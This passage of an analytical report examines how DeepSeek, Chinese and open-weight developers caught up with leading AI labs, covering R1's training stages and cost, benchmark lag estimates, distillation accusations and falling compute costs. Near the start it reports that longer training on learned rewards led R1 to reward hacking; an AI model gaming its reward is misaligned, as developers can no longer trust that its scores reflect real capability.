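DeepSeek made most of the readable solutions for stage 1 by keeping R1-Zero's correct answers and having people and another model rewrite them. For stage 3 it used rejection sampling, generating several answers to each problem with the stage 2 model and keeping the correct ones. Only the last stage used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, and only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives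 a similar explanation for the order, which is that learned rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

R1-Zero already scored within two points of the final R1 model on the AIME. The later training stages mainly turned a strong problem-solver into a usable product, so a rival interested only in mathematics could have skipped most of them.

### How close R1 came, and what it cost

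DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China.

| Benchmark | Content | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2,061 | 2,029 |
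| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 equalled o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer. It was behind o1 in science and well behind in factual knowledge, to which this kind of training adds little. On GPQA, a science benchmark, it scored slightly below the 73.3 that OpenAI reported for o1-preview. R1 had probably not memorised the mathematics problems, because it also solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which was published after its training. On the same exam, o1 solved 80 percent.

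In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That total covers about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for R1-Zero, about 80 hours on the same chips for R1, and $10,000 for generating training examples.

The $294,000 figure excludes the most expensive part, the base model. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on that model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The figure also excludes salaries, failed experiments and preparatory work with a smaller model on a different type of chip, the A100. DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in the document that gave the cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek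 says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

The figure is still a useful guide to the cost of adding reasoning to a model that a lab already has. It was about 5 percent of even the low estimate for the base model. The additional training raised DeepSeek's ECI score from 133.1 for the ordinary V3 model, released on 26 December, to 139.7 for R1, released less than four weeks later. R1 was also cheap to use, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

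### The small replications of early 2025

Soon after R1 came out, university groups obtained similar effects cheaply. In January 2025, a Berkeley group reproduced R1-Zero's type of training for about $30 in a project called TinyZero. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned to check its own work, but only in an arithmetic game.

Muennighoff and colleagues went further with s1, also in January. They collected 1,000 hard questions, had Google's Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on them, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to imitate that reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At test time, they could also make the model reason longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It solved 57 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 27 percent for Alibaba's original model and 45 percent for o1-preview. But it scored 60 percent on graduate-level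 science questions, below o1-preview's 73 percent.

A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics, so Alibaba's model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. The examples taught it to reason at greater length and check its work. So s1 showed that this behavior is cheap to add to an existing model, but not that a frontier model is cheap to build, because Alibaba had paid for the base model and Google for the model that supplied the reasoning.

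DeepSeek's own experiments separate the two contributions. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, after which the model solved 47 percent of the 2024 AIME. It trained another copy to imitate 800,000 examples prepared for R1, and that copy solved 72.6 percent. Imitation was cheaper and worked better, but it requires a stronger model to imitate. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 29 percent, three times GPT-4o's score. It also had a higher Codeforces rating than GPT-4o but scored far lower on graduate-level science and on LiveCodeBench, another programming test.

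Reinforcement learning on models of this size improved quickly, though. In March 2025, less than seven weeks after the release of R1 and the paper explaining how to build it, Alibaba released a new 32-billion-parameter QwQ. Alibaba described the model as comparable to R1 and credited reinforcement learning applied to "robust foundation models" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Why the lag depends on the starting point

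"DeepSeek caught up in four months" is true if the clock starts with o1-preview. OpenAI had better models soon afterwards, and starting with them gives other answers:

| OpenAI model and start of the count | First rival to match it on the ECI | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, released 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1, released 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3, announced 20 December 2024 | Grok 4 (0.2 points lower) | 201 |
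| o3, released 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (0.2 points lower) | 84 |

R1 matched the full o1 in 34 days, judging by the AIME alone. But R1 scored 3 points below o1 on the ECI. DeepSeek's May 2025 update still scored slightly below o1, although by then the difference was within the margin of error.

The estimated lag also depends on the index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and finds when a proprietary model first reached its score. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, on which R1 did not surpass OpenAI's September models, and puts R1 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview. The same calculation with Epoch's scores gives 34 days, because the ECI places R1 almost 4 points above o1-preview, at a level that no public model had reached before o1.

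The answer depends most on whether o3 is counted from its announcement or its release. OpenAI presented o3's results 99 days after o1-preview and a month before R1. If the announced model was about as capable as the one OpenAI released in April, R1 was 7.3 points behind it in January. In September, OpenAI's best reasoning model had led its closest rival by 6.6 points. On that assumption, DeepSeek had reproduced the method but was roughly as far behind the best model OpenAI had announced as the closest rival had been in September. Replicating a method brings a follower to where the leader was when it revealed the method, and OpenAI had improved its models since then.

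### What made the method easy to copy

The recipe turned out to be simple. OpenAI's announcement left open whether o1 depended on something more elaborate, and DeepSeek tried two such ideas. One was to reward each step of the reasoning separately, but the steps were hard to define and judge. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did in Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search did not scale. Moonshot, working separately on Kimi k1.5, also used neither. Followers may have lost some time on failed approaches because of OpenAI's secrecy, but the successful method used little that was new.

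DeepSeek also had most of the parts beforehand. Its researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. They also trained a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, which they chose because it predated o1 and could not have learned from o1's outputs. Its AIME score reached 22 percent, compared with 8 percent for Alibaba's own chat version. DeepSeek does not make clear whether it ran this experiment before o1 came out. If it did, R1 was partly a parallel discovery, and the 130 days understate how long the work took. Unlike the Alibaba model, V3-Base was trained on web pages that contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose.

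It is harder to judge how much o1 helped rivals by proving that the approach worked, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. A lab that has seen the two charts can commit its chips to reinforcement learning with much less risk. Six companies released reasoning models within six months of o1, and none of them had released one before. That timing suggests the proof mattered, even for labs that already had what they needed to build one.

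Replication probably depended most on having a capable base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on the AIME, and the method began to work well at 32 billion and above. Size was not the only factor, since the Alibaba model that did improve also had 7 billion parameters, but it came from a series specialised in mathematics. By late 2024 many companies had a good enough model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists hard questions, a reliable way of checking the answers, and enough computing power as the other requirements.

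Later advances only partly share these features. Followers can still see what the leader has achieved and still have strong base models, but checking a model's work is harder outside mathematics and contest programming. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each test took too long, and R1 improved on V3 by only 7 points on SWE-bench, compared with 41 on the AIME. DeepSeek called training on tasks that can't be reliably checked an open challenge.

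The computation required also grows. OpenAI charted o1's progress against computation on a logarithmic scale, where a steady rise means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last.

Open-weight developers took longer to pass each successive OpenAI reasoning model. On Epoch's scores, an open-weight model from another company passed o1-preview after 130 days, o1 after 220 and the released version of o3 after 286. The lag later shrank. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days behind the proprietary frontier when its parameters became public in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November.

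## Have Chinese and open-weight developers closed the gap?

Chinese and open-weight developers have not closed the gap, and how far behind they are depends heavily on the test. Lags measured in 2026 range from five weeks to ten months. Most broad measures fall between two and eight months, and some show the lag shrinking while others do not.

### Two groups that overlap

"Chinese" refers to where a developer is based, and "open-weight" to how it releases a model. The two are easy to confuse because Chinese companies have built most of the best open-weight models since early 2025, but not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid API. In Epoch AI's data, that model scored 149.1 on the ECI in the spring of 2026, slightly below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 later in April.

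American companies release open-weight models too. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the proprietary frontier, by Raschka's count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 9 points below the closed GPT-5 model that OpenAI released two days later. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind when it came out, about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

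The count also starts on different dates for the two groups. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its parameters on 4 November. It was therefore 52 days behind the frontier on its first day as a Chinese model and 64 days behind on its first day as an open-weight model.

### What the broad indexes show

Using data up to October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 ECI points. For the period since January 2026, it gives four months and 8 points. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6's range, for instance, is 148 to 159.

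The four months are hard to square with the eight points. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Individual models in Epoch's table were also further behind than the average suggests:

| Open-weight model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Earlier model above this level | Days behind, at least |
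|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 173 |
| GLM-5.1, from Z.ai | 7 April | 149.9 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 243 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 153 |

GLM-5.1 missed GPT-5's score by less than a tenth of a point, so counting near-ties as matches would give much shorter lags than this strict count does. Four months is probably at the low end of what the ECI supports.

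Raschka's lags come from another index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index between versions, so old and new scores are hard to compare. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo had 323.

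Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters, and 93 days behind 29 days later, because no open-weight model had improved on it. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is lowest at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had beaten it before K3.1 Pro arrived about 100 days later, the lag would have risen to 195 days, with an average of 145. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the real average may have been lower, but it was certainly more than the 64 or 95 days at release.

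### Public and private tests

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about two months behind, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

CAISI's method resembles Epoch's but works with individual tasks. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

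P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then converts θ to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so mathematics, where DeepSeek was nearly level, counted as much as cybersecurity, where it was far behind.

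| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, but 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. PortBench involves rewriting programs in another language, so the skills differ somewhat, but both tests measure software engineering. Secrecy doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's weaker results, because the model also did badly on cybersecurity problems that CAISI took from a university's training platform.

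A broader comparison from the spring of 2026 reached a similar conclusion. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For a series of scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, it measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model to reach that score. Across roughly 110 such measurements, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models changes the results little after July 2024 but makes the earlier lag longer, because Meta still had the leading open-weight models then.

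The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train on published questions or very similar tasks, intentionally or not. Closed labs presumably do this too, but have less to gain from it. Private benchmarks can also understate how good open-weight models are. The people who run them often use outside companies to host the models, so that the questions don't reach the developer, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. CAISI avoided most of this problem and still found a gap of eight months. It ran DeepSeek's model on cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA result before drawing conclusions.

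CAISI is part of a government that treats China as a rival in AI, so its findings warrant some caution. But it fixed its list of tests before it had the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which benchmarks to report. CAISI's next full assessment of a Chinese model was also more favourable. It found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

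### One model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its own figures made the model look level with the frontier. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (long tasks that a model does with software tools) and that none was a serious test of mathematics. Broader indexes gave quite different lags for the same model:

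| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 37 to 49 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days, from the release of the parameters |
| ECI, as estimated by scaling01 | 133 to 161 days |

The first and last rows give ranges because no earlier model had exactly Kimi K3's score. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 ranked between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. On the ECI, scaling01 estimated its score at 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. That estimate is based on a handful of early results and has a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2.

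Coding accounts for much of the difference. According to scaling01, agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier in coding. For example, it did as well as Claude Fable 5 on a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In July 2026, the two countries could reasonably have been considered level in programming assistants, but not in mathematics.

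Cybersecurity is another weak area. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly below the leading American models. In earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short, narrow tasks, a lag of four months, and like the older Claude Opus 4.5 on long exercises in simulated networks, a lag of seven months. Previous open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests, so the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk.

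### Looking back and looking forward

These are all calendar lags, so they are backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. It is close to catch-up time, except that the leader keeps improving and followers can keep learning from it.

The forward-looking and backward-looking gaps are the same for any level that a follower has already reached. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 130 days, so the forward-looking gap in September 2024 and the backward-looking gap in January 2025 were both 130 days. The two gaps differ for levels that no follower has reached yet. An average of completed cases leaves out every gap that is still open, including any that will turn out to be unusually long, so estimating today's forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

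scaling01 made such a forecast by fitting trend lines to the best Chinese and American scores on the ECI. It projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 through Project Glasswing and which scaling01 estimated at 161 points. The Chinese line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range from just under 9 months to just over 14. Moonshot and Z.ai were each improving faster than the national line and would get there in a little under 9 months. The forward-looking gap is longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of about 5 months because the American line is steeper and because Mythos Preview was itself a jump.

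Kimi K3.1 Pro allows a rough check of the forecasts. On the Progress Index it passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated within a point of Mythos Preview, and its weights came out less than seven months after Mythos Preview launched. That is faster than any of the central forecasts, but it doesn't refute them, because the Progress Index had also placed Kimi K3 closer to the frontier than the ECI estimate did.

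### Has a Chinese model ever been first?

No Chinese model has led the ECI, where every leader since GPT-4 has been American. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest on the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 when it appeared in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That was two points more than Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which each scored 53. Willison called it the first time an open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier.

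Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index in July. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot made the new model by training Kimi K3 further, so the company moved up without building a new base model.

Chinese models have led narrower rankings. GLM-5.2 topped an agentic coding ranking in June 2026, and Kimi K3 topped a web page design ranking in July. Headlines saying China has caught up are often based on results like these.

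### Near parity or a stable lag?

Journalists and market analysts have made most of the case for near parity. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, as the newspaper disclosed. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, measured the performance gap at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

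A percentage gap can shrink while followers stay exactly as far behind as before. Take two models 8 ECI points apart and a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and let both models improve at the same rate:

| Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 137 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 165 | 157 | 88% | 77% | 13% |
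| 185 | 177 | 98% | 96% | 2% |

The shortfall nearly vanishes because both models approach a perfect score. This effect alone can't explain a fall from 9 to 6 percent in one month, and GLM-5.2 probably accounts for most of it. Over a year or more, though, percentages on a fixed set of tests are a poor measure of whether anyone is catching up.

SemiAnalysis makes a more careful argument for convergence in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and compares models within each era on the benchmarks of the time. It finds that open-weight models matched the closed model that began each new era in half the time it took in the era before. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and the choice of benchmarks was partly subjective. The first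 model of an era is also easier to match than later ones. Open-weight developers needed more than twice as long to pass o3 as to pass o1-preview. They can therefore copy each new idea sooner than the last and still remain several months behind the best model.

The case for a stable lag comes mainly from people who use broad statistical indexes. Epoch's average estimates of the lag barely changed between 2025 and 2026. CAISI described an American lead of roughly eight months as typical, although it found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2. Forecasts of the lag depend on the index used. When scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never did on the ECI. The Intelligence Index favours coding and agentic work, where Chinese developers have gained fastest, while the ECI gives more weight to hard problems, where they have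 gained less.

Some expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

For general capability, the evidence better supports a stable lag of roughly four to eight months through the summer of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against this, but one release cannot establish a new trend. Its second-place ranking and 64-day lag also both come from Artificial Analysis, whose indexes had been favorable to Kimi K3 as well.

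### Neither overtaking nor escape

A steady lag is roughly what one would expect if diffusion is stronger than reinforcement but the leaders have some other advantage. In the earlier formula for the monthly change in the capability gap, c + (r − δ) × G, the gap stops changing when

G = c / (δ − r),

which gives a stable positive gap only if the leader has a standing advantage in speed (c is positive) and diffusion (δ) is stronger than reinforcement (r). In the earlier example, c was 4 points a month, δ was 4/30 and r was zero, so the gap settled at 30 points. If r rose to 2/30, the gap would settle at 60. Reinforcement half as strong as diffusion would thus double the gap, and the leader would still not escape.

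The record of Chinese and open-weight developers only partly fits the view that AI leadership will keep changing hands. The forces that help followers catch up have kept them within reach of the leaders, but in nearly four years no Chinese company and no open-weight model has taken first place on the ECI. Followers who mostly learn from the leaders can stay a steady distance behind them indefinitely.

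If AI leads reinforce themselves in the milder sense, with a small group pulling away from everyone else, the lag should grow. The private benchmarks offer some support for this, since the lag on them grew between early 2025 and spring 2026. The British cybersecurity tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro are evidence against this. Nothing so far looks like the leading group breaking away, though slow widening would be hard to detect with measurements this noisy.

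Time lags are less useful for testing whether AI leads reinforce themselves after automation, because a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap grows. The gap on the ECI grew from about 7 points to 8 between Epoch's two measurements, which is too small a change to count as an early sign of reinforcement.

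## Why have followers caught up so quickly?

Followers have caught up quickly mainly because it costs less to match a leading model than to build it first. A leader's ideas reach its rivals through staff, papers and rumour, and rivals can train their own models on the output of the leader's. The cost of reaching any given level of capability also falls several-fold a year. Progress may also get harder as models improve, which would slow the leader first.

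These forces work against a large gap in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI judges each way of catching up by whether it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, a method that doubles the training efficiency of both labs does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

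### Ideas travel with people

The simplest way to learn a rival's methods is to hire someone who has used them. Researchers also talk to friends at other labs, read papers and work backwards from what a product can do. Sometimes it is enough to know that another lab has made a breakthrough, because that shows effort on the same problem will pay off. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect.

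The spread of reasoning models after o1 is one example, and an earlier one comes from biology. For months after Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that outline to recover most of the advance in its own program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 percent on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Epoch AI estimates that it needed about half the training compute.

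Methods may spread faster than release dates suggest. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out 165 days after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, working out the method took only a small part of that time.

A follower can gain only so much this way. Even if it fully understood a new model on the day of release, it would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could learn everything that works by copying. Research on other industries also suggests that spillovers are modest. A company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology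 raise their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is a poor proxy for capability, but Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Ideas and people also move towards the leaders. Large labs read DeepSeek's papers and can outbid smaller labs for staff. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore concludes that spillovers do not favour followers by much.

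That conclusion is a little too strong. When people move between two labs, the lab that knows less gains more, even if equal numbers move in each direction, because a lab gains nothing from hearing about a method it already uses. Among labs with similar resources, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, this could erase a lead within months. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up in ideas this way and still be behind.

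### Learning from the leader's model

Distillation gives a follower some of the leader's skill without the leader's methods. The follower collects answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to make each token of those answers more likely. This is efficient because a teacher's worked solution provides a target for every token, including on problems the student could never have solved alone, while reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples for R1 and its smaller offshoots had around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion targets in total.

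Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. Some of the evidence comes from the Alibaba models that DeepSeek trained on these examples. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more pre-training compute to match their scores on the science benchmark GPQA, and roughly hundreds of times more to match their scores on a mathematics benchmark. These figures are so far apart that neither is a good guide to general capability. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for only some of this result.

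In 2026 American labs accused Chinese rivals of large-scale distillation of their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all in breach of its terms of service. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The next table converts these counts to tokens at 10,000 per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

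| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

Since 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning, every developer here except DeepSeek would have had ample material, but that doesn't show how much they benefited. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it counted exchanges and did not estimate how good the models would have been without them. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it supports export controls on chips and argued that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are.

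*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, went further, calling distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. Some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also on the list, came out a month after R1. DeepSeek could have used these models only for later versions.

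If the accusations are broadly right, distillation can work within weeks. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The alleged campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier in coding but months behind in mathematics, as one would expect if distillation had helped. However, Moonshot may simply have put more work into coding.

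Distillation transfers some abilities poorly. A small student can learn a way of reasoning but can't store much knowledge. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 94 percent in mathematics and 62 percent on GPQA, while its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 84 and 34 percent. Students may also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, so a follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

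### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The price of using AI at a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated how the lowest price of reaching various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill changed over three years. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

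The price of a given score falls fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches it. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold for another, the 2024 AIME.

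These falling prices are weaker evidence that followers are catching up than they seem. Both models in the GPQA example belong to OpenAI, so the example shows a company undercutting its own price. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) similarly argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leaders' models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. The prices also exclude the cost of training a model, which a follower must pay before it has one to run.

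Training a model to a given performance also takes less compute each year, but estimates of how much less vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that better methods reduce the compute needed 2- to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold across several estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds yearly gains that differ by a factor of 16.

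*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of gains in compute efficiency. The access effect is that a lab needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that a lab reaches a higher level with the compute it already has. The access effect helps followers reach the leader's old level, but by then the performance effect has taken the leader further. A company can therefore stay ahead by continuing to advance, but it is hard to keep a fixed capability exclusive. For example, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

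A rough calculation shows how large a lag these effects should produce. Suppose the leader has k times the follower's compute, both labs increase their training compute g-fold a year, and both benefit from the same efficiency gains of h-fold a year. If capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, then

lag in years = ln k / ln(g × h).

The safety report puts g at about 5 for the largest training runs. The table below shows how the lag varies with h when k is 10. The last column assumes that distillation helps the follower as much as tripling its compute would, which reduces the effective gap to 3.3-fold.

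| Efficiency gain per year | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with distillation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 4 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 2.5 months |

Most broad measures put Chinese developers two to eight months behind. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, access to the same methods and some help from distillation should be about that far behind, even if its researchers are no better than the leader's. In this calculation, the lag stays constant because both labs' effective compute grows at the same rate.

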